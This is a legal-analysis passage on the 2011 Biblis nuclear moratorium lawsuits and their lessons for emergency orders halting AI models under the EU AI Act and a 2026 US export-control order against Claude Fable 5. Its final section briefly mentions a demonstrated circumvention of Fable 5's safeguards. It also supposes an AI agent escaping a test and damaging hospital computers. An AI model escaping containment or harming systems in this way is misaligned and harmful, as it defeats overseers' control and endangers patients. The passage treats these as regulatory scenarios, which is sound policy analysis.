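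The large utilities nevertheless had legal departments, outside lawyers and strong financial reasons to examine the orders closely. Lang and Lang point out that managers who decide not to challenge an unlawful order, at a cost of 261 million euros, need a sound justification, or they may face claims for failing to protect the company. A Bundestag overview of the utilities' nuclear lawsuits also refers to section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act, which sets out directors' duties. When EnBW finally sued in 2014, it said it had to protect its shareholders' interests.

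EnBW's main owners were the state of Baden-Württemberg and municipal bodies, so, as Lang and Lang note, the state was commercially on both sides of the lawsuit. A victory for EnBW would largely have moved money from the state budget to a company in which the state held a large share. This may help explain why EnBW was reluctant to sue, but Lang and Lang doubt that such political considerations would legally excuse the company from pursuing those responsible for its losses.

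The duty to go to court first also has a disadvantage for the public. It gives companies a financial reason to challenge such orders, but if they don't, an authority that acted unlawfully faces almost no consequences. Companies are least likely to sue when an order is popular, because they then have the most to lose by suing. Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Lower Saxony never had to defend their shutdown orders in an administrative court and paid no damages for them. If RWE had also chosen not to sue, an administrative court might never have examined the moratorium.

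### The appeals

EnBW had one month to appeal the Bonn judgment (Kraev, 2016, *Regional Court Dismisses German Utility’s Damages Claim Over Reactor Shutdowns*). The higher regional court in Cologne had jurisdiction over any appeal by EnBW, and the one in Celle over any appeal by E.ON. An appeal could have reopened questions such as how quickly a lawsuit would have restored production, whether the companies should at least receive compensation for the first days or weeks, and how much public hostility a company must accept before a lawsuit becomes an undue burden.

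No appeal judgment followed in either case. In June 2017 the utilities signed a contract (*Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*) with the federal government on paying for nuclear waste. Section 4 required them to withdraw any pending lawsuits listed in an annex, to pay the costs of those suits, including the defendants' recoverable legal costs, and to give up future claims based on the same facts. Any pending appeal could therefore not lead to a ruling, and if there was no appeal, the judgments were already final.

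The energy-law journal ZNER printed the Hannover judgment in 2016, and Martin Altrock called it very important in his *Editorial* for that issue. But the Hannover and Bonn judgments are first-instance decisions and do not bind other courts. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, never had to decide whether a company must sue immediately over a popular emergency measure to keep its claim for damages.

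## RWE's damages suit and the withdrawal of all the claims

RWE had challenged the shutdown orders while they were in force. The courts in Bonn and Hannover later faulted EnBW and E.ON for failing to do so. On 25 August 2014, eight months after the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's complaints, RWE sued the Federal Republic and the state of Hesse for damages in the Essen regional court. The company did not name a figure that day, according to German Economy Online's *Bone of contention Biblis* (2014), a translated press report. Raue LLP, the law firm that defended Hesse, puts the claim at 235 million euros.

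The Essen court never ruled on RWE's damages suit. RWE and the other nuclear operators gave up their claims over the moratorium as part of a much larger agreement on paying for nuclear waste.

### RWE's advantages over EnBW and E.ON

RWE had sued in time and also had a final judgment in its favour. A German civil court deciding an official liability claim must normally accept an administrative court's final ruling between the same parties on whether an order was lawful. Hesse could therefore hardly argue again in Essen that the orders were lawful. The Federal Republic had more room to do so because RWE's lawsuit in Kassel had been against Hesse.

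RWE also chose a safer period for its claim than EnBW, which had sought compensation up to 6 August 2011. EnBW's claim for the last seven weeks failed because its shutdown order had expired by then. RWE's claim covered lost profit and extra costs during the three months of the shutdown, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*. German Economy Online also reported that only those three months were at issue. If so, the letters that Großmann and Bouffier exchanged in June 2011 can have added little to the claim, because they concerned a restart after 18 June.

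### Fault, causation and the lawful alternative

RWE still had to show that an official had been at fault, and Hesse could point out that the scope of section 19(3) was unsettled in 2011. German courts also tend to excuse an official if a panel of judges has shared the official's view, but the courts in Kassel and Bonn had both found the orders they examined unlawful.

Evidence from the state parliament's inquiry made it harder to argue that officials had made a mistake despite taking care. The nuclear department in Hesse's ministry believed that section 19(3) was the only conceivable legal basis, but that the federal letter of 16 March did not come close to showing that its conditions were met. Finke told Puttrich and her senior staff that afternoon that the department had serious legal doubts, but advised them that Hesse had to carry out the federal ministry's request. Officials from Hesse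 and Lower Saxony had already raised such doubts at a meeting in the federal ministry the day before, where Lower Saxony's minister cut his own official short. The Hessischer Landtag published all this in June 2016, while RWE's case was pending.

Hesse could argue that its officials were not to blame for following a binding federal decision. But that would have shifted the blame to the federal government, and the evidence there was no better for the defendants. Niehaus's working group had prepared longer and more detailed reasons for the shutdown. Hennenhöfer and Jürgen Becker, a state secretary in the federal environment ministry, instead sent the states another unit's shorter draft, which the inquiry's main report calls legally flawed. Because RWE had sued both governments, it did not need to know in advance which was at fault.

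The defendants could also deny that the orders had caused the loss. On 15 March, three days before it received the order, RWE had announced that it would shut down Biblis A. Puttrich told the inquiry that neither the federal government nor the states had expected a lawsuit that week, because all the signs suggested that the companies would cooperate. A court might have concluded from this that RWE would have stopped the reactor without an order.

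The Federal Republic could not easily portray the shutdown as voluntary. RWE kept Biblis A running until the order arrived, and its announcement responded to a shutdown that the government had already made public. Röttgen had also said at the press conference on 15 March that the state would impose the shutdown by its own authority, not through agreements or contracts with the companies.

Finally, the defendants could argue that a lawful order would have caused the same loss. This argument would probably have succeeded where the defect was the missing hearing, but it was much weaker for the substantive defects. To use it there, the authorities would have had to show that they had a sufficient reason to stop Biblis in March 2011 and would have acted on it.

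They could have pointed to the aircraft risk or the unfinished safety work at Biblis A, but they had let the reactors run despite both. The Kassel judgment's result is more clearly binding than its reasons, so the Essen judges might have had to examine the substance themselves, as the Bonn court did for EnBW's reactors.

### How much electricity RWE lost

The orders covered two reactors for 92 days, but RWE had not planned to run both throughout. Under the maintenance schedule in force when Hesse issued the orders, Biblis A would have run for 91 of those days, until its outage on 17 June. Biblis B was due back on 22 May and would have run for the last 27 days, bringing the total to 118 reactor-days.

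The table compares this schedule with other assumptions a court might have made. The third column uses experts' 2011 estimate of one million euros in lost profit per idle day. The last column divides RWE's claim of 235 million euros by the number of reactor-days.

| Assumption | Reactor-days lost | Loss at 1 million euros a day | Daily loss needed to reach the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reactors run for the whole period | 184 | 184 million | 1.3 million |
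| Both follow the original maintenance schedule | 118 | 118 million | 2.0 million |
| Biblis A follows the schedule, Biblis B stays off | 91 | 91 million | 2.6 million |
| RWE restarts Biblis A as soon as it has sued | 14 | 14 million | 16.8 million |

The original schedule does not fit the claim well. A Biblis reactor could generate about 29,000 megawatt-hours a day, so a loss of two million euros a day works out to almost 70 euros per megawatt-hour. Electricity cost roughly 50 to 60 euros per megawatt-hour on the German exchange that spring. Even with no production costs, RWE could not have earned 235 million euros from 118 reactor-days at those prices. Large extra costs would have had to make up the difference.

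If both reactors had run for the whole period, RWE's claim would amount to about 44 euros per megawatt-hour, compared with about 45 euros for EnBW's. RWE may therefore have calculated its loss as if both reactors would have been available throughout, although the similarity could be a coincidence. The defendants would certainly have objected, because RWE had taken Biblis B offline on 25 February, two weeks before the earthquake in Japan.

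They could also have disputed the last 27 days at Biblis B. In April RWE extended the overhaul to 15 June, and a pump then failed. RWE could have argued that it extended the overhaul only because the order had removed any reason to hurry. But the defective seal in the pump would presumably have delayed the restart even without the order. German civil courts may estimate a loss that nobody can calculate exactly, but RWE would have needed to present some evidence that it could have finished the work by 22 May.

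### Whether RWE should have restarted Biblis A

RWE's decision to leave Biblis A off after suing was the largest threat to its claim. RWE had lost only 14 days of production when the lawsuit suspended the order on 1 April, and it lost the other 77 days afterwards.

Niehaus told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that he had seen no prospect of damages for an operator that sued but did not use the suspensive effect of its lawsuit. He thought the governments risked paying damages only once they ordered immediate enforcement, so he first warned his superiors about damages when he proposed that step. If he was right, holding back the order protected the public budget as well as sparing the governments a quick court ruling.

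Niehaus's view seems too strict. RWE had challenged the orders in court, so it had a strong argument that section 839(3) did not bar its claim. Hesse's threat to order immediate enforcement also gave the company a reason not to spend money on a restart.

But RWE could have tested whether Hesse would carry out its threat with fairly little effort. It could have reported that it planned to restart, waited for the immediate enforcement order, and then asked the court in Kassel to restore the suspensive effect. If the court had refused, RWE could have shown that it had done all it could. Instead, it made no preparations.

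A court could have reduced the damages under section 254 of the Civil Code. RWE would then have recovered its losses for the first two weeks and perhaps part of its later losses. On this view, RWE was likely to receive some damages but unlikely to receive 235 million euros.

This fits the little the press reported about a possible settlement. In April 2016, when EnBW lost in Bonn, DW cited sources familiar with the case who gave RWE a fair chance of settling with the government for a smaller sum. This evidence is weak because the sources are unnamed and the article does not mention a hearing in Essen or a proposal from the judges.

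### How the two governments divided the liability

Hesse announced in August 2014 that it would coordinate its defence with the federal government, but its environment ministry said that the federal government should pay any damages. According to German Economy Online, the ministry argued that Hesse, like all the other states, had followed federal requirements, including when it acted without a hearing.

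Hesse relied on Article 104a of the Basic Law, which divides public expenditure between the federation and the states. Under paragraph 2, the federation bears the expenditure that results when the states act on its behalf, as they do in nuclear supervision. The federal government could point to paragraph 5, under which each side pays its own administrative costs and is liable to the other for proper administration. Damages for an unlawful order arguably fall under either rule, because they result both from carrying out a federal task and from failing to administer the law properly.

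Much therefore depended on whether the federal ministry had taken over the power to make the substantive decision. The leading case on this question also came from Biblis. In 2000 the federal government negotiated with the utilities about safety improvements at Biblis A without involving Hesse, which challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court. Hesse lost, but the judgment of 19 February 2002 helped it in the later dispute. The court held that the federal government can take over the decision without a formal instruction, or even without saying so, and that whether it has done so depends on how the state could understand its conduct.

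Veit applied this to the moratorium in a memo of 30 June 2011. The federal ministry had chosen the legal basis, written the reasons, asked for uniform action in every state and directed the safety review. He concluded that Hesse was entitled to assume the ministry had taken over. The ministry maintained that it and the states had decided jointly. Veit replied that the Constitutional Court had ruled out such shared responsibility, because the power to decide must lie clearly with one side or the other.

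Like Röttgen, Hennenhöfer denied that there had been any instruction, and he called the letter of 16 March a drafting aid. Merkel said nobody had needed to discuss instructions because a federal ministry issues them only when it disagrees with a state.

Documents from the time make that description hard to accept. The Bavarian environment ministry noted on the day of the letter that Berlin had asked it to adopt the text word for word without fail. That afternoon, after speaking to the environment ministry, the federal justice ministry recorded that the letter would direct the states to shut down the reactors. The main report of the Hessischer Landtag inquiry concluded that the letter was binding. Its judgment on who was responsible needs some caution, because Bouffier's own party supported it and members from three opposition parties filed dissenting reports. But the Bavarian and federal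 ministries had no reason in March 2011 to help Hesse avoid paying damages.

Even if the federal ministry had taken over the decision, it was unclear whether it also had to pay. Niehaus testified that his ministry had studied this question after the 2002 judgment. Because Article 104a distributes costs without mentioning instructions, the ministry inferred that the federation could be liable whenever it made clear what it wanted and a reluctant state complied. In a paper of November 2003, the ministry accordingly assumed that financial responsibility would shift as it does after an instruction. The federal and state officials who discussed the paper then declared it moot. Niehaus added that a state official who considered a case too risky would still insist on a formal instruction, because nobody could be sure that the courts would agree with the ministry's reading.

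Hesse's case was weakest on its failure to hold a hearing, because the federal letter had not told it to skip one. But if the defence of lawful alternative conduct had defeated any claim based on the missing hearing alone, the damages would have depended on the order's substantive defects, most of which came from the federal ministry's reasons. Hesse therefore had a respectable case for making the federal government pay most of the damages.

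### The promise of 15 March 2011

Hesse also cited a federal promise. Bouffier testified that at the meeting of 15 March the federal government had assured the premiers that it would not leave the states "out in the rain" if the utilities resisted. No minutes of the meeting exist, and Merkel, Röttgen and Pofalla could not remember such an assurance. Hennenhöfer thought someone might have said it, but he insisted that the statement was political and did not release the states from liability. He doubted that the Chancellor had the power to release them.

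Two of Bouffier's colleagues supported his account. Gätcke said Bouffier had told the cabinet and the governing parties about the promise on the day he returned from Berlin, and Puttrich said he had informed her too. Neither had attended the meeting, and both belonged to the side that would benefit.

The federal ministry's own statements are better evidence of an agreement. In November 2011, a year before the dispute over costs became open, Finke recorded a telephone call in which a ministry official told him about the Chancellor's assurance. On 27 November 2012, Jürgen Becker wrote to Hesse about the lawsuits in Kassel. He warned that if Hesse lost because of what his ministry considered a false account of the facts, the earlier agreements on sharing the burdens of the moratorium might not readily apply. The warning would normally imply that such agreements existed. Becker told the inquiry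 that he could not explain the letter and that it should perhaps have referred to "alleged" agreements.

His letter also shows that the argument about money affected the defence in court. Hesse had told the Kassel judges since May 2011 that the federal ministry had made the decision, an account that would have helped the state recover its costs. The ministry feared it would also help RWE win. Puttrich replied on 11 December 2012 that Hesse would do everything it could to have the lawsuits dismissed and saw no reason to question the agreement on costs. Hennenhöfer later complained that the two governments were arguing with each other instead of jointly resisting unjustified claims.

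The inquiry's main report found that the federal government had made a political promise, and the letters support this. It is much less clear what the promise covered. Bouffier could not remember anyone using the word "damages", and he had mainly wanted it to be clear that the federal government was responsible for the decision. He said that premiers do not ask a Chancellor to put her word in writing, and that nobody at the meeting had doubted the shutdown was lawful. A court would have struggled to derive an obligation to pay a specific sum from such a conversation.

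### How the lawsuits ended

While the damages suits were pending, the federal government and the utilities were negotiating over the cost of storing nuclear waste, which was far larger than the damages at stake. The plant operators were responsible for this cost, and nobody knew how high it would eventually be. In April 2016 a government commission recommended that the operators pay a fixed sum into a public fund and that the state take over the storage and its financial risks.

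The operators accepted, and on 9 December 2016 they wrote to the parliamentary groups in Berlin that they would withdraw a number of lawsuits. *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*, by the Social Democrats Vogt and Heil (2016), lists cases about nuclear waste, the suits over the moratorium, and several suits for access to documents. The federal parliament was due to vote on the waste law the following week. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* newspaper wrote that the operators had removed the last obstacle to the agreement (cited in Thalman, Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2016, *Nuclear utilities waive claims / Scrap bonus for combustion engines?*).

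The value of the withdrawn claims is uncertain. DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities?* (2016) reports 20 lawsuits worth 800 million euros, and Thalman and her colleagues quote a *Spiegel Online* estimate of 600 to 800 million. Both figures are lower than the 875 million euros the three utilities originally claimed over the moratorium alone. The press may have discounted the claims that EnBW and E.ON had already lost at first instance.

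The waste law took effect on 16 June 2017, and the federal government and the utilities signed their contract ten days later. Under section 4 of the *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*, the companies withdrew their pending suits "in return for" a permanent release from liability for the waste. They also promised not to challenge the waste law and to keep their subsidiaries from suing. The German Vattenfall company had to ensure that its Swedish parent did not sue.

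The contract awards no damages for the moratorium. The utilities instead paid into the waste fund. RWE did receive something for its claim, since withdrawing it was part of what the company gave in exchange for the release. Nobody put a value on the withdrawal, but its value was probably small. DW puts the utilities' payment at 23.6 billion euros and cites an expert estimate of more than 50 billion for the total cost of disposal. RWE's whole claim was one per cent of the payment, and its realistic value was lower. Continuing an uncertain case over that amount would have made little sense if it endangered the agreement.

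Hesse was not a party to the contract, but it benefited because RWE dropped the suit against both defendants. The two governments no longer had to settle which of them would have paid. In effect, the federal government had protected Hesse from RWE's claim, regardless of what Merkel had promised in 2011.

Jochen Stay of the anti-nuclear group Ausgestrahlt told DW that the offer was little more than a public relations exercise. His group calculated that the withdrawn suits amounted to only seven per cent of the 12 billion euros the utilities were still seeking over the phase-out. Vogt and Heil welcomed the withdrawal but asked the companies to end their remaining disputes, including those before international arbitration tribunals.

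Stay was right that the utilities had kept their most valuable claim. Three days before their letter, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that they were entitled to some compensation for the phase-out, so they had little reason to drop that claim. But his percentage compares the amounts the companies demanded, and the phase-out claims eventually brought them only about a fifth of the 12 billion. The utilities also gave up everything they had asked for over the moratorium, which his percentage barely reflects.

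### What the administrative cases cost Hesse

Hesse did have to pay the costs of the cases it lost in Kassel and Leipzig. The state's new environment minister, Priska Hinz, listed them in February 2014 in response to the question by Schmitt and colleagues.

| Item | Euros | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Court fees | 1,097,472.00 | Calculated by the ministry; bills for 365,824.00 had arrived |
| Hesse's lawyers | 958,193.70 | Billed |
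| RWE's lawyers | 958,193.70 | Calculated by the ministry |
| Legal advice on the orders, 17 and 18 March 2011 | 1,090.84 | Billed |
| Total | 3,014,950.24 | |

The total is provisional because the Kassel court had not yet determined how much Hesse owed RWE for its lawyers. The ministry assumed that RWE's lawyers had cost as much as its own. The fees were high because German court and lawyers' fees rise with the value of a case. The law caps that value at 30 million euros for court fees, and Hesse's figures match the maximum for both cases.

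Before issuing the orders, the ministry spent only about 1,100 euros on outside legal advice. De Witt's firm charged this for two days in March 2011, when the ministry already had the federal letter and was drafting the orders.

Hinz reserved the right to ask the federal government for the money under Article 104a(2). This was harder to argue than the claim for damages, because the federal government could describe the cost of defending a lawsuit as an ordinary administrative expense, which each side bears itself. The 2017 contract did not help Hesse either, because it made the utilities pay only for suits that were still pending, and the cases about the shutdown orders had ended in 2013.

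### The separate compensation for the phase-out

In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay the utilities about 2.4 billion euros. This was compensation for the Thirteenth Amendment, the statute that ended nuclear power in stages until 2022, and not for the 2011 moratorium. Some press reports had already confused the two disputes. DW, for example, wrote in December 2016 that the Constitutional Court had ruled on the sudden shutdowns of 2011, when the court had ruled on the amendment.

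The court largely upheld that statute but found two faults, described in the preamble to Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Parliament had not provided compensation for investments the companies had made in reliance on the 2010 lifetime extension. It had also left RWE and Vattenfall with electricity production rights that they could no longer use in their own plants before the final shutdown dates.

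The contract compensates the companies for both. The federal government pays 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour for the unusable electricity. According to the federal environment ministry, RWE received compensation for 25.9 million megawatt-hours allocated to Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had been out of operation since 1988. At that rate, the compensation comes to about 860 million euros, several times what RWE had claimed for the three months at Biblis.

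The moratorium indirectly limited what the companies could later recover, even though the shutdown orders were unlawful. The Constitutional Court protected only investments made by 16 March 2011, the day the federal ministry sent its letter to the states, because after that date the companies could no longer rely on the longer operating lives.

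## What the rulings imply for emergency orders to halt AI systems

Neither German court considered AI, so any lesson for AI has to be inferred from a dispute about two reactors. But an authority that stops an AI system in a hurry could easily repeat Hesse's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act now contains rules for such orders, and a US government order in June 2026 raised most of the same issues.

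### How the AI Act allows authorities to stop a system or a model

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from the AI systems that companies build with them. National authorities are mainly responsible for supervising the systems, and the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

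National authorities must proceed in stages. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must first evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority restricts or prohibits the system on its national market. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

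The procedure in Article 79 largely avoids the dispute over suspected danger in section 19(3). A suspicion is enough to start an evaluation, but the authority must find non-compliance before it can demand a withdrawal. This is close to Rebentisch's view that an authority with only a suspicion should investigate. Article 82 of the Act also lets the authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk.

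The Commission has more freedom with general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Broadly, this is a risk that comes from the most capable models and has a significant impact across the EU. Oddly, the provision sets no such condition for the harsher measure of withdrawal. A court would probably still expect comparable evidence, because the Commission could otherwise avoid the condition by requesting a withdrawal instead.

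The Commission has good tools for finding that evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also start a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

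Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Although the Commission only "requests" a measure, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

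The fine may not always be enough to make a developer comply with a withdrawal order. A developer with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros would face a maximum fine of 600 million. If it earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it about a billion euros in revenue. Its lost profit might be lower, and defying the Commission would have other drawbacks, but paying the fine would not clearly be more expensive than complying.

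### When the developer has to be heard

Developers' main procedural rights come from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Article 79 of the AI Act applies it to AI systems, and Article 94, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends it to providers of general-purpose models with the necessary adjustments. An authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. Before acting, it must give the company an appropriate period of at least ten working days to comment.

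The authority can skip this hearing if health, safety or another public interest protected by the legislation makes the measure too urgent to allow one. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Hesse would have struggled to defend its order under these rules. The ministry's main excuse for not hearing RWE first was that the company already knew what the ministry was planning, and Article 18 contains no general exception for that. Even if urgency had justified issuing the order without a hearing, the ministry would have had to hear RWE in the following days or weeks, which it never did.

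### Who would issue the order in Germany

Germany was late to name the authority responsible for AI systems. Parliament adopted the implementing law, known as KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, became the market surveillance authority for the AI Act the next day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

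A dispute like the one between Hesse and Berlin is less likely now that a federal agency issues such orders itself. A minister could still press the agency to act, and the Commission could still have views about a system built on a model it supervises. But the agency that issues the order would also have to assess the system, and could not easily claim that another government had done so.

Under Germany's ordinary court rules, a lawsuit would suspend the agency's order, as RWE's did in Hesse, unless a federal statute rules this out. The Telecommunications Act rules it out for the same agency's telecom decisions. If no statute does the same for an AI order, the agency would have to order immediate enforcement. Otherwise, a developer could sue and put its system back online the same day.

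### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented order to halt an AI model is a letter about Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, which the US Commerce Department sent to the American developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

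The government required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the models, but it did not explicitly order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice. The government therefore caused the suspension, but Anthropic chose how to comply. If Anthropic sought compensation for losses from American customers, the government could argue that its order had not covered those customers, much as the German defendants could point to RWE's early promise to shut down.

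The department's legal basis was at least as uncertain as section 19(3) had been. The department relied on a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports for foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Mayer Brown still thought the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about military intelligence.

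It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had told industry in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access to controlled technology.

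The government could respond with two arguments. The first is that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) also suggests that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. He calls the legal framework plausible but thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

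Unlike Hesse, the American government had a specific indication of possible danger, because someone had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon operable. But Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

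The letter did not help settle this because, according to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the security concern. RWE could at least read Hesse's reasons, though they were poor. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the government had evaluated the risk. He said that another part of the Commerce Department does such assessments and that letters of this kind did not require a review by other departments.

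Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to respond. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a claim from a source familiar with the company that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had more of a chance to respond than RWE did, because the conversation concerned a particular fault. The Kassel judges would still have asked whether the responsible authority had invited the company to comment on the order.

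On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It seems the department could have exempted the employees on the first day. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding them might keep out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The department withdrew the remaining controls after about two and a half weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's statement that nobody needed a licence any more. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including measures to detect security problems.

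Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, had meanwhile asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once it could use the models again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice by its law firm. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the government had the power it claimed. RWE's case, by contrast, continued after the shutdown orders expired because the company planned to seek damages.

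### A three-month suspension of a whole class of models

The American order concerned two models from one developer, but a moratorium like the German one would cover several developers at once. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at one company and damages computers in several hospitals. Eight developers, including that company, offer models of similar capability in the EU. The Commission wants all eight to withdraw their models for three months while the AI Office investigates.

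Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a model, presumably including temporarily. It contains no separate procedure for suspending a class of models. The Commission could send eight decisions on the same day, but each would need sufficient grounds of its own. An announcement by European leaders would not replace those decisions, just as Merkel's announcement did not bind RWE.

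The incident is strong evidence about the first developer's model and much weaker evidence about the other seven. The Commission might want to define the class by the computing power used in training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. This threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine, but as grounds for a withdrawal it would have the same weakness as the age of the German reactors, because it is poor evidence of whether a particular model could repeat the incident.

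The Commission could still have a good case against all eight if the agent escaped through a software tool that every developer uses, or if the instructions that caused its behaviour also work on the other models. The AI Office could test this by running the same task on each of them. Such tests might take hours or days, whereas inspecting a reactor can take months, so a lack of time would be a weaker excuse for having no specific facts. Reproducing the behaviour in another model would provide the kind of evidence that Hesse did not have, though failing to reproduce it would not prove that the model was safe, because models can behave differently from one attempt to the next.

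**Discretion and proportionality.** The Commission would have to explain why it needed to withdraw each model completely. If the danger came from agents acting on their own, the developers might disable those functions and keep ordinary question-answering. They could also limit access to vetted customers or monitor certain uses more closely. The Commission would also have to consider customers, since a hospital or software company may have built its own systems on a model and be unable to replace it quickly.

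The Commission would also need a reason for making the suspension three months long. If the AI Office expected test results after two weeks, the Commission could limit the suspension to two weeks and extend it for the models that failed. A developer whose model passed should not have to wait for the slowest investigation to finish.

**A 48-hour hearing.** This is much shorter than the ten working days in Article 18, so the Commission would have to show that the danger was too urgent to allow ten working days. It would also still have to hold a proper hearing later. The short hearing would still be worth holding, as this possible timetable shows.

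| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | The Commission learns of the incident and asks the first developer to suspend its model at once. |
| Monday, 18:00 | The Commission sends the other seven developers its intended measure and reasons, with questions about their models and safeguards. |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | The AI Office tries to reproduce the incident on each model. |
| Wednesday, 18:00 | The developers' replies are due. |
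| Thursday | The Commission decides separately on each of the seven models. |
| Following weeks | The developers comment in full, and the Commission reviews every suspension. |

The Commission could plausibly act against the first developer without waiting, because that developer's agent had already caused harm. It would need a better explanation for acting as quickly against the others, especially if it had let their models run for days after the incident. Hesse had the same difficulty justifying urgency for Biblis B, which was offline anyway.

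**Enforcement during a lawsuit.** The developers would have to sue the Commission in the EU's General Court, where a lawsuit does not suspend the contested measure (Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). They could ask the court's president for a suspension, but they would need a serious legal argument and a threat of irreparable harm, which lost income alone normally does not establish. The models would therefore probably stay off for the three months, unless a developer was willing to risk a fine.

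If the Bundesnetzagentur issued a similar order against an AI system, a German administrative court would hear the dispute, and the agency would normally need an immediate enforcement order from the start. Hesse managed without one because RWE did not use its right to restart Biblis A, but an AI developer with impatient customers might restart its system.

If each of the eight developers lost five million euros in profit a day, a 92-day suspension would cost them about 3.7 billion euros in total, more than four times what the German utilities claimed. To win damages from the Commission, the developers would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects them, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. The Commission would be most at risk of liability if it had suspended all eight models without examining seven of them.

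The Commission would probably have to pay much less for failing to hold a hearing. It once prohibited a merger by the French company Schneider Electric without properly hearing Schneider on an important objection. In 2009 the Court of Justice accepted that this was a serious breach, but it allowed compensation only for certain costs of the renewed procedure, not for Schneider's much larger loss on selling the other company in the merger. As in German law, a company needs more than a procedural mistake to recover its lost profits.

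### Two ways to read the Biblis case

Biblis can be read as showing that proper procedure is an inexpensive way for a government to reduce its legal risk. Hesse could have asked RWE for comments and still issued its orders on the same Friday. It could also have spent more on legal advice than the 1,100 euros it paid before shutting down two reactors. Hesse lost in court, paid about three million euros in costs, and spent years arguing with the federal government over who would pay a much larger claim.

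An official who feared a catastrophe from an AI model could also reasonably draw the opposite conclusion, that it is better to issue a legally flawed order today than a sound one next week. The governments wanted the old reactors off for three months, and the reactors stayed off. Biblis never ran again. No government paid damages for the moratorium, and Hesse's costs were tiny compared with the possible damage from a reactor accident.

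This second reading describes the outcome accurately, but it makes the governments look more skilful than they were. They benefited from RWE's decision to leave Biblis A off, from the failure of EnBW and E.ON to sue in time, and from a settlement about nuclear waste that had little to do with the orders. Parliament also passed a law that permanently closed the reactors. An authority could not count on any of this.

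The reading is most persuasive when an authority must choose between a flawed order and none. Biblis doesn't fit that description well, because Hesse had time for a short hearing and the governments had longer, more detailed reasons available. An authority can do much of the work for an AI incident beforehand, including choosing tests, writing questions for developers and drafting the immediate enforcement order. It can then follow the procedure without losing much time.

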